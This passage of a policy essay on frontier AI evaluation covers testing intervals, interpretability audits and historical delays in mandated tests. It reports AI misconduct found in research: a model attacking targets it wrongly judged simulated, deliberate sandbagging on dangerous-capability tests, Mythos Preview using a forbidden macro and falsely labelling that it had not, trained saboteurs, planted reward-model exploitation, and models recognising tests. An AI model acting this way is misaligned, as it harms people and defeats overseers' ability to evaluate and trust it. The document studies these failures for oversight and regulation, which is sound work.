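Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. This seems right to me, since a model that attacks people whenever it can persuade itself that they are simulated is dangerous to real people too.

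Models might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that a model might do this on a test of dangerous capabilities to improve its chances of release. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests, but it accepts that its ways of measuring whether a model knows it is being tested are imperfect. Tests of a model's internals might help too. Until there is a remedy, a new behavioural test may start to become less useful the day it is first used, however difficult its tasks are.

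### When developers test again

AI companies have timed their tests by computing power, the calendar, or both. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective computing power, which counts improvements in training methods as well as the amount of computing, more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for tests after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and in ways of drawing out a model's abilities. All three companies have since revised these documents.

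Such commitments are hard to enforce from outside. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Many commitments used phrases such as "as appropriate", and some had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. The scores cover only what companies promise, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

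Whatever the interval, a model can become dangerous between two tests. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins for this reason: the developer acts when a model comes near the danger level, before it gets there. The margin has to cover the progress a developer expects before the next test. Using AISI's two estimates for cyber abilities, the longest task that models can do would grow this much:

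| Months between tests | If abilities double every 8 months | If they double every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs much stronger safeguards once it can do hacking tasks that take an expert ten hours (an invented threshold). If the developer tests every six months, it should start adding them when a model can do tasks of about six hours on the slower trend, or about four hours on the faster one. A developer that set its margin in November 2025 and never revised it would have been acting too late by February 2026.

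The staff also need time to think about the results. STREAM asks developers to state how much time the staff had for this before release. McCaslin and colleagues worry that in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, or more than one a month. If a test takes four weeks to run and the developer releases the model two days later, the evaluators will have had little chance to investigate a strange result, and readers couldn't tell that from the scores.

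STREAM also asks developers to predict how models will perform in the near future and to state which findings would prove their conclusions wrong. Together these come close to giving an evaluation an expiry date. For instance, a developer might write that its conclusion would fail if a model completed a certain range, and that it expected this within six months. The standard, written with advice from 23 experts, so far covers chemical and biological benchmarks. It applies only to reporting, so a company could follow all of it and still have run a poor test or allowed far too little time.

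### Six months at twice the pace

Setting a fixed interval between tests means assuming that models will keep improving at roughly the same speed. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined benchmark score 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself.

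At that pace, six months brings as much progress as 11.4 months used to, or anywhere from 9 to 17 months across the confidence interval. To allow only as much progress between tests as before, a developer that tested every six months would now have to test about every three:

```
new interval = old interval ÷ speed-up
             = 6 months ÷ 1.9
             ≈ 3.2 months (2.1 to 4.0 across the confidence interval)
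```

A trigger based on raw training compute wouldn't correct for this, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If a company's training compute grows fourfold a year, a fourfold trigger goes off once a year whether its models improve at the old pace or twice as fast. Effective compute is a better basis in principle, but the developer has to estimate how much its methods have improved, which is difficult and gives it some room to choose a convenient answer.

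A law shouldn't use the 1.9 figure directly, because it describes one company and a benchmark score made up mostly of well-specified tasks. Progress in other areas, such as towards biological weapons, could be slower or faster. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes one of the company's founders, Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up its research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* traces the estimates from at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, to about 1.7 in a later card and then 1.9. Part of the rise came from including models that Anthropic had not released.

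Published reports go out of date for the same reason. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had understated the acceleration already under way. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, began as a yearly publication, but Bengio and colleagues published an early update in October 2025 because a year was too long to wait. They noted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since January. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

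Anthropic finished training at least one new internal model, and probably two, during the 11 weeks METR spent on its assessment. The company had released neither, so a law requiring evaluation only before public release would not yet have applied to them.

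## Interpretability checks and when they could be required

Models increasingly recognise behavioural tests, so regulators have a reason to want checks of the models' internal workings too. By December 2026, researchers could find some hidden problems this way, but mostly ones that colleagues had planted for them to find. Nobody could yet use such a check to show that a model had no hidden problems. A law could already require developers to give assessors access to their models and to report the checks they run, but a regulator would struggle to justify blocking a model because of its score on such a check.

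### Three ways to look inside a model

As a language model processes text, its neurons (small computing units) produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that sorts these activations into groups. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of an imaginary AI with three neurons. Researchers have it process text about cats in many contexts and average its activations, which might come to 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If the activations on a new text point in the same direction, the text probably has something to do with cats. Researchers need examples of what they are looking for, so they can't use a probe to search for a problem nobody has thought of.

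Researchers can also break activations down into features, which are patterns that ideally each stand for one concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a small number of features. Anthropic used one in 2024 to find features for famous people and countries in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance, but they do have to work out what each feature means.

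*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a test in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A feature for "ends in 91" was active before the tool ran, which suggests that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on it.

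In an audit for hidden objectives, auditors try to find out whether a model is pursuing a goal that it conceals. They may talk to the model, search its training data and examine its activations. To measure how good the auditors are, another team first trains a known problem into the model.

### Anthropic's planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran such an exercise on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden goal was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that grades a model's answers during training. The researchers had trained Claude on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and hide that it was doing so. To win, the auditors had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting its grader, not just notice the odd recipes.

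Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested an AI investigator on a problem that human teams had already tried to solve. It succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers ran many investigators at once and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to its success. These rates may be too high because the researchers had also used the model being investigated while developing the investigator.

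Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the same model with different software. In earlier work, a sparse autoencoder had helped investigators only if its training data included the documents about the fictional study. With an autoencoder trained on ordinary text, the new investigators could find a feature for chocolate in recipes but not one for the grader's flaws.

Investigators did better with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. With this tool, they could find the hidden goal without seeing any training data.

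However, the researchers applied the tool at a layer (a stage of the model's processing) where earlier work had located the relevant concept. When they used a later layer, the descriptions didn't mention the reward model. Auditors of a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read. The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model is reading, so the researchers use them as leads and look for other evidence.

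The exercise shows that auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective, even one as indirect as this. At a 42% success rate, though, most audits of this model would have missed it, and the exercise doesn't show how to interpret an audit that finds nothing.

### More models, and a blind trial

One planted objective can't show how well a method works on others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, for *AuditBench*. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model. With conversation alone, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It used a helper model to write varied openings of texts, which the target model continued outside its usual chat format.

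Tools that used the models' internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models. They made little difference on many of the others, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%.

Even these results may be optimistic, because some ways of planting a behaviour make it unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

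Auditors also do better if they know what they are looking for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blind exercise with ten models and one team of auditors. Probes and sparse autoencoders showed promise only afterwards, once the researchers knew which models had underperformed on purpose.

Anthropic had more success with an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor, helped by an automated agent, identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. This was mainly a test of behavioural auditing, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

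Three successes out of three are also weak statistical evidence. If a check finds all *n* planted problems, and these are independent examples of one kind of problem, then the lowest detection rate still plausible at 95% confidence is:

```
lowest plausible detection rate = 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Planted problems, all found | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
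| 59 | 95% |

### Accurate signals that didn't correct the errors

Finding a problem inside a model doesn't mean anyone can fix it there. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as an emergency or a dangerous drug combination. The open model Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A probe of its activations did far better, scoring a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time.

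The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions, but the two percentages measure different things. Some of the probe's accuracy may also have come from writing style, because doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only the source of a text would score about 83% on the same measure (the average of 132/144 and 188/256). The actual probe clearly detected more than the source.

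The researchers then tried to correct the errors by changing activations. Their best method corrected 19 of Qwen's 79 missed hazards (24%) but made 4 of its 65 correct answers wrong. Changing the features from a sparse autoencoder corrected none of the errors, although 3,695 of those features were associated with hazards. The autoencoder was trained on only the 400 cases, so a better one might have worked. A method tested on another model did no better than random changes.

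A regulator could still use an accurate probe to decide which answers a person should review. But this probe detects the kinds of hazard that doctors had labelled, and a low score is weak evidence that other kinds are absent.

Developers can also use what they find to fix the training. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its activations represented the user as a Russian speaker, which led them to faulty training examples where someone had translated the question but not the answer.

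### What individual neurons reveal

Researchers turned to features because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons make sense after all. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the cat-and-car neuron in this view detects a pointed, V-shaped outline.

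Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, in 2023, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a sample of 500. Some of that increase comes from better tools, but the two figures use different standards.

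Later work supports part of the argument. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's researchers wrote descriptions of neurons and gave them to an AI judge, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what activates a model's neurons and what the neurons add to its output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron responds to questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, and adds "John" to both answers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

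Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), is more directly useful to regulators. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified open models, though they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. The researchers also examined methods for making a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, most of which appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If a developer claimed to have removed such knowledge, a regulator could ask for a check of that claim.

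It is much harder to show that nothing dangerous remains. A model with a million neurons has two million responses, counting positive and negative separately, so if 2–4% are unexplained, that leaves 40,000 to 80,000. Even a complete list of neurons might not be enough. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, points out that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

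### Should a law require any of this?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in April 2025 that it was too early to make companies run interpretability checks, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models.

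Amodei's November 2026 proposals for an AI law include no separate duty to run interpretability checks, though he presents the proposals as a minimum, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. His 2027 goal still looks ambitious. In the AuditBench study, the most successful investigator, which did not use interpretability, missed 42% of the planted behaviours.

Sceptics doubt that the neuron results change this much. Nanda called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* describes it as solid work that some people have oversold.

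Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams decomposed the same AI into features and got different results, and that these features generally failed to beat simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection. If a pass mark were based on such features, two laboratories could get different readings from the same product, as happened with the 1970 crash dummy.

A law that named a method could also become outdated quickly, and developers would still have to run that method. In 2024, legislators might reasonably have chosen sparse autoencoders. By 2026, these had done poorly in audits, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that ordinary neurons could describe a model's computations just as compactly.

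These objections don't apply to requiring access to models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) points out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, which developers of the most powerful models often keep private. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether the methods work on the models that matter most. If legislators waited for proof that the methods work before requiring access, they would make that proof harder to get. Access creates a risk that somebody steals the weights, but assessors could reduce it by working on the developer's computers.

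### What companies already do

Anthropic publishes some interpretability results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. During the audit of Mythos Preview, for example, researchers found that the model had used a macro (a shortcut for a series of commands) after being told not to, then added a label stating that it hadn't used one. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was trying to mislead whoever graded the task, although it never said so.

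Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used these descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers caution that the percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't show how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

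Outsiders are beginning to get access too. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements for Goodfire and three other organisations to work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Without a legal duty to grant access, companies still decide which assessors to admit and what they may examine.

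### Duties that match the evidence

The methods have reached different stages of readiness:

| Method | Stage in December 2026 | What it needs next |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Work in individual studies when researchers have labelled examples | Tests on new data and in other laboratories |
| Sparse autoencoders | Prototype, with weak results in audits | A consistent gain over conversation alone |
| Descriptions of activations | Prototype that Anthropic uses to find leads | A way to check claims about a model's reasoning |
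| Descriptions of neurons | Prototype | Blind tests on hidden problems in frontier models |
| Audits for hidden objectives | First small blind trials | More auditors and more realistic planted problems |

Legislators could already require developers to keep records and give assessors access. Because nobody has to pass a test, legislators need evidence only that assessors can use the access and work securely. Developers should keep the exact version they examined, the settings and the results. Access should include training data as well as weights. In the second audit of Anthropic's planted objective, investigators who could search only the early training data often found the fictional study almost immediately.

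A regulator should require reports on an interpretability method only once there is evidence that the method has found at least one known problem, so that readers have something to compare the results with. Several methods already meet that condition. The report should include the model version, the layers examined, and how often the method raised false alarms in ordinary use. It should also include checks that found nothing, because otherwise developers could publish only their most impressive discoveries. A developer that ran no checks should have to say so.

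Developers could take part in blind trials, in which an outside body plants problems in some copies of a developer's model and leaves others unchanged, and auditors try to tell which are which. This tests the audit, so a poor result shouldn't by itself block the original model. Voluntary trials could start now. Before making them compulsory, regulators need evidence that different laboratories get similar results from the same procedure, and that success on planted problems predicts success on natural ones. They could test whether it does by using problems that developers have already found in real models. The organisers would also need a steady supply of new planted problems, because human auditors can't repeat a trial once they know the answer.

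Requiring models to **meet a pass mark** would take much stronger evidence. The regulator would have to name the problem and know how often the check finds it, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether other laboratories get the same result. To show a detection rate of at least 95%, auditors would have to find 59 out of 59 planted examples, or miss only a few in a larger trial. The examples should include models trained to hide the problem. The regulator would also need evidence that developers can't just train a model to satisfy the check, as European carmakers tuned their engines to the official test. Even then, a pass would mean only that the model probably doesn't have the problem the regulator named.

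## How long the delays lasted and what caused them

Nobody knows when an interpretability check could support a pass mark, but older mandatory tests suggest how long such waits last and what prolongs them. The table lists nine testing duties with their original deadlines, including deadlines that lawmakers later replaced. In December 2026 the United States had no federal duty to test frontier models, so both AI rows are European.

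| Duty | Set | First deadline | Usable test | Enforced | What the regulator did at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hormone screening | 1996 | 1999 | 2009 | 2009 | Waited |
| EU ban on selling animal-tested cosmetics | 1993 | 1998 | 2021 for skin allergy, none for reproductive toxicity | 2009–2013 | Extended twice, then held firm |
| US automatic crash protection | 1970 | 1973 | 1973 | From 1986 | Overruled in court, then extended and cancelled |
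| US exhaust limits | 1970 | 1975 | 1971 | 1980–1994 | Overruled in court, then extended |
| EU road test for diesel NOx | 2015 | 2017 | 2015 | From 2017 | Held firm, with a tolerance |
| US "C2 by '92" | 1987 | 1992 | 1984 | Gradually | Kept the date, but many ratings came later |
| US encryption standard FIPS 140-3 | 2019 | 2021 | 2020, with a long queue | 2021–2026 | Held firm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2024 | 2026 | One standard in 2026 | Due from 2027 | Extended |
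| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | 2025 | None named | Fines from 2026 | Held firm |

The American hormone and airbag rules were both more than ten years late, but the lack of a ready test explains much more of the hormone delay. EPA issued its first orders for hormone tests ten years and two months after its deadline, and it was still validating tests for all but the last six months of that time. Automatic crash protection began to reach new cars 13 years and two months after its first deadline. The replacement crash-test dummy was ready within a month of that deadline, so the missing test explains little of the delay. A missing test explains none of the delay in exhaust limits, because EPA had published the test procedure four years early.

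Regulators who kept their deadlines had usually made the duty easier to comply with. Cosmetics companies could keep using old ingredients, agencies could keep their old encryption modules in existing systems, and car makers were allowed a tolerance in on-road tests. Developers of general-purpose models have to evaluate them but don't have to reach a set score. The high-risk AI rules were less flexible, and lawmakers postponed nearly all of them together.

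### Six causes of delay

Most of the duties were late for more than one reason. This table gives the clearest examples of each cause and a judgement about whether more money or staff would have removed that cause.

| Cause | Clearest examples | Would money or staff have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved science | Cosmetics, some hormone tests | Partly, over many years |
| Slow agreement | AI Act standards, OECD approval of skin allergy tests | Only a little |
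| Too few testers | FIPS 140-3, Common Criteria | Mostly, after time for training |
| Litigation | Crash dummy, exhaust limits | No |
| Weak management | Hormone screening | Not by themselves |
| Lobbying and politics | Airbags, exhaust limits | No |

Of the causes of delay, gaps in the science are the ones that funding resolves least predictably. The European Commission funded research on alternatives to several kinds of animal test, but only some of the alternatives, such as those for skin allergy, made good progress.

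A shortage of testers is the easiest cause of delay to fix, provided that hiring starts early. Reviewers can take a year or two to train, so an agency that waits for a queue before hiring will have that queue until the new reviewers are ready. Extra staff help much less when the delay comes from slow agreement. The committee on AI standards was already very large, and more experts would also have meant more comments to settle.

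In 2021, EPA's hormone programme had money for more staff than it employed, which shows that a bigger budget doesn't fix weak management. Its planning had been poor from the start. According to *Failure to Launch*, EPA promised in 1999 to validate nine Tier 1 tests within two years, but the work took about ten years. Some of the delay was bad luck in the laboratory, but an agency that expects to finish in two years won't hire contractors or set aside money for ten.

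Lawsuits delayed some duties and revived others. Car makers' lawsuits removed the crash dummy and reopened the exhaust deadline, while environmental groups' lawsuits twice pushed EPA to set dates for hormone screening. The effect of lobbying is harder to measure, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company can't comply or doesn't want to. California could check car makers' claims about exhaust controls in 1964 because outside suppliers had already built such controls.

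These nine duties can't be used to estimate an average delay. Most are well documented because something went visibly wrong and auditors, judges or campaigners investigated. A test that arrived on time and worked would have attracted much less attention. Two of the nine are also unfinished, so their final delays are unknown.

### How often American agencies meet deadlines

Larger studies have examined the related question of how often US agencies write rules by the date Congress sets. The best-known, Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), used the Unified Agenda, the federal government's regular list of rules in progress. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) gives the 2008 study's main figures. About 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline. On average, agencies finished 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days for significant actions.

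Those averages cover only finished rules, and there may be many that agencies never finish. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, traced 390 laws passed between 1947 and 1987 that let the Interior Department regulate. By 1990 only 41% had led to a final rule. Even among the 72 laws that ordered the department to act, 27 had produced nothing. Where the department did act, the median time from the law to the first proposed rule was 19 months.

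Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, also used the Unified Agenda and found that agencies met 47.4% of 2,684 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014. The rate was above 70% in 2000, when 188 deadlines fell due, and below 35% in 2011, when 180 did, so the number of deadlines can't explain the difference. Many of the 2011 deadlines came from two large, complicated laws, one on health insurance and one on finance. The finance law alone required more than 400 rules within a year, according to Wu, and agencies had written only 224 of them by May 2023.

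The on-time rate also depends heavily on which deadlines a study counts. In Atherley's data, EPA met 64.5% of its deadlines on time, the highest rate among the ten agencies with the most deadlines. But GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2005) examined 338 deadlines from three parts of the 1990 clean air amendments and found that EPA had met 256 of them late, 94 by more than two years. Another 45 were still unmet, which leaves 37, or 11%, on time. The period probably explains part of the gap, since many of the clean air deadlines fell in the early 1990s, and Atherley estimates that agencies met fewer than 21% of their deadlines before 1995. Atherley also had to rely on due dates reported by the agencies, and about 1,600 deadlines lacked the information needed to judge whether they were met on time.

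EPA officials told GAO that they had missed the dates because of consultation with interested parties, competing priorities and lawsuits. This is the agency's own account, but it suggests that agencies often miss deadlines for lack of time and agreement even when the science is settled. Meeting one deadline could also mean missing another. EPA left 15 rules on household cleaners and similar products unfinished because it had turned to more hazardous pollutants. It was also late with 19 reviews of whether its existing standards still protected the public, which were due within eight years of each standard. Any law that relies on an agency to keep a test up to date may face similar delays, because the review competes with newer and more urgent work.

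### What deadlines do to speed and quality

Deadlines seem to make agencies slightly faster. Yackee and Yackee describe the effect that Gersen and O'Connell found as modest, and report that Gersen and O'Connell attribute this to how little courts can do when an agency is late. Some courts automatically order a late agency to act, while others treat the missed deadline as only one factor to weigh (Sylvester, 2024).

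Lavertu and Yackee (2014), in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, studied federal rules proposed over ten years. Agencies were more likely to finish a rule that had a statutory deadline, because they were more likely to commit to a target date for it. But those target dates were less accurate than the dates for other rules, and agencies tended to finish after them. EPA's repeatedly postponed date for its oestrogen test fits this pattern. Companies that plan around an agency's forecast may therefore need to be most cautious when the law sets a deadline.

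Rushing can also lower a rule's quality. Atherley cites research linking deadlines to weaker analysis of a rule's effects, since hurried officials are less thorough. An agency can meet its deadline with a temporary but binding interim rule, or with a direct final rule, which skips the usual public comments. Atherley counts both as successes, so some of the 47.4% counted as successes had less scrutiny than a normal rule.

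Agencies did better with deadlines set by judges, meeting nearly 80% of just under 600 court-ordered dates in the same period. In 1993 a union and a campaign group asked the federal workplace safety agency to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, which is dangerous to inhale. Little happened for nearly ten years. After the campaigners won in court in 2002, the agency agreed to a timetable and met its dates for the proposed rule in 2004 and the final rule in 2006. Fear of a judge may partly explain this, but the agency had also helped to choose the dates and had known about the problem for a decade. More than 500 of the court-ordered dates applied to two departments, so the 80% rate may not hold elsewhere.

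Congress often picks a deadline for reasons unrelated to the work of writing the rule. *A Race for the Regs* finds that between 1995 and 2014, Congress was more likely to set rulemaking deadlines when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. The paper attributes this to political allies hurrying to secure their policies before they lose power.

A missed deadline isn't always a failure, either. *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978), a study for ACUS, a federal advisory body on administrative procedure, argues that a deadline for routine work is too loose to be useful if staff meet it in most cases. That makes sense for processing applications, but it is a poor principle for a mandated evaluation, where a company can face fines because somebody else was late.

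### How far this applies to AI

The evidence on agencies and committees probably applies to AI with little change, because the same kinds of people will write the rules. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for its first rules. Atherley estimates that going from a proposed rule to a final one usually takes 500 to 600 days, not counting the work before the proposal. If the rules were 508 days late, the average for significant actions, and the rest of the earlier example stayed the same, the first verifier's report would move from December 2029 to May 2031, nearly four years after enactment.

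The evidence on building tests applies less well to AI, because AI evaluations are mostly software. EPA's contractors needed rat tissue and laboratory equipment for the oestrogen test, whereas a second institute can copy an AI evaluation and start running it almost at once. This should shorten the stages that establish whether a test gives repeatable results. ARC-AGI-3 went from preview to full release in eight months, while the crash dummy took about seven years. That comparison overstates AI's advantage, though, because nobody has had to show that ARC-AGI-3 predicts any harm. Software also doesn't speed up human uplift studies much, because they still need participants.

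There are only about five frontier AI developers, so regulators need fewer testers than they do for pesticides or cars and have fewer companies to consult. But each company has more influence over the outcome, and evaluators have few models on which to check a pass mark. Evaluators also have no record of AI catastrophes to compare with the scores, whereas crash researchers could study real injuries. It may therefore take longer to show that an AI evaluation measures the right thing, even if it takes less time to show that it gives stable results.

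AI models that can detect a test and behave differently during it lengthen the lag further, a problem that doesn't arise with pesticides. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's software, which detected emissions tests and lowered the car's emissions while they ran. The EU needed eight years to develop a road test that was harder to cheat.

When new models come out every few months, a test stays useful for less time, so the same test lag does more harm even though the test takes no longer to build. Frequent releases partly offset this by giving evaluators new models to try the test on.

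AI can also help to build tests, by writing tasks and code or grading answers. Evaluators then have to check the AI's work, since AI graders sometimes disagree with people. The larger difficulty is that AI speeds up the development of models too. Take a test that needs eight months to build and becomes outdated 16 months after work on it starts, and suppose that AI doubles the speed of both. Suppose also that officials need six months after the test is ready to write it into a rule:

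| | Original pace | Both twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Test is ready | Month 8 | Month 4 |
| Rule requires the test | Month 14 | Month 10 |
| Test is outdated | Month 16 | Month 8 |
| Useful time under the rule | 2 months | None |

At the faster pace, the test is ready four months sooner, but it is outdated two months before anyone has to use it. For the test to stay current for even the original two months after it becomes mandatory, officials would have to write the rule in two months instead of six.

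## How to set a deadline when the test is not ready

Before legislators name a test in a law, they can estimate whether it will still be useful when companies have to run it. Tests of AI abilities that improve quickly often won't be. It is usually better to name the risk in the law, let qualified evaluators choose the current test, and decide in advance what happens if anyone misses the deadline.

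### Will the test still work on the first day?

A test named in law tells a regulator something on the first day of the duty only if:

```
useful life > time from specifying the test to the first day of the duty
```

Suppose the useful life starts when evaluators finish building the test and fix its specification. They then validate it, officials write it into a rule, and companies prepare to comply. Every length in this example is an assumption:

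| Step | Assumed length | Ends in month |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators build and specify the test | 4 months | 4 |
| Evaluators validate it | 6 months | 10 |
| Officials write the rule | 6 months | 16 |
| Companies prepare to comply | 12 months | 28 |
| Test's useful life, from the end of the build | 8 months | 12 |

The duty starts in month 28, but the test expired in month 12. The test stayed useful for eight months and would have needed to stay useful for more than 24. Even if officials wrote the rule while evaluators validated the test, the duty would start in month 22, ten months after the test expired. If companies also got no time to prepare, the duty would start in month 10, and the test would be useful for two months.

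Models can change a great deal in the 24 months after specification:

```
growth = 2^(24 ÷ doubling time in months)

doubling every 6 months: 2^4 = 16 times
doubling every 4 months: 2^6 = 64 times
```

These doubling times are also assumptions, but they are close to METR's estimates for the length of software tasks that models can complete. Poleg, who charts METR's data, gives a doubling time of about 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023. METR (2026) cautions that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. This growth doesn't mean that models become 16 or 64 times as dangerous.

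To last 24 months, the test would need tasks 16 or 64 times as long as the longest that models can do when evaluators specify the test. If the longest takes a skilled person five hours (another assumption), the new tasks would take 80 or 320 hours, which is two or eight working weeks. Evaluators would struggle to time people on tasks that long. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

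### Naming the risk instead of the test

Now suppose the law names a risk, such as help with cyberattacks, and requires a qualified evaluator to test for it with a method that still separates safe models from dangerous ones. Officials can start writing the rule at once. Under the same assumptions, they finish in month 6 and the duty starts in month 18, ten months earlier than before.

Evaluators need ten months to build and validate a test, so they would start one in month 8 to have it ready in month 18. It would expire in month 20. They would therefore need a new test every two months, and would always have several in development:

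```
tests in development = (build time + validation time) ÷ (useful life − validation time)
                     = (4 + 6) ÷ (8 − 6)
                     = 5
```

Five overlapping projects for one risk would be expensive, and there may not be enough evaluators. Faster validation would help most. Evaluators might validate a general method once, including how they set up the test and score attempts, and then check only the new tasks each time. If this cut validation from six months to two, the formula would give (4 + 2) ÷ (8 − 2) = 1, so one team could keep a working test available all the time. If validation took eight months or more, no number of teams would be enough, because every test would expire before anyone could rely on it.

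This approach has drawbacks. Regulators can't easily compare results from different tests, and a developer can't know in advance exactly how its model will be tested. An evaluator who is free to choose can choose an easy test. Under a statute like the one in the crash dummy case, an agency would have trouble defending a fine based on a score from a test that changes every few months.

### Dates, triggers and backstops

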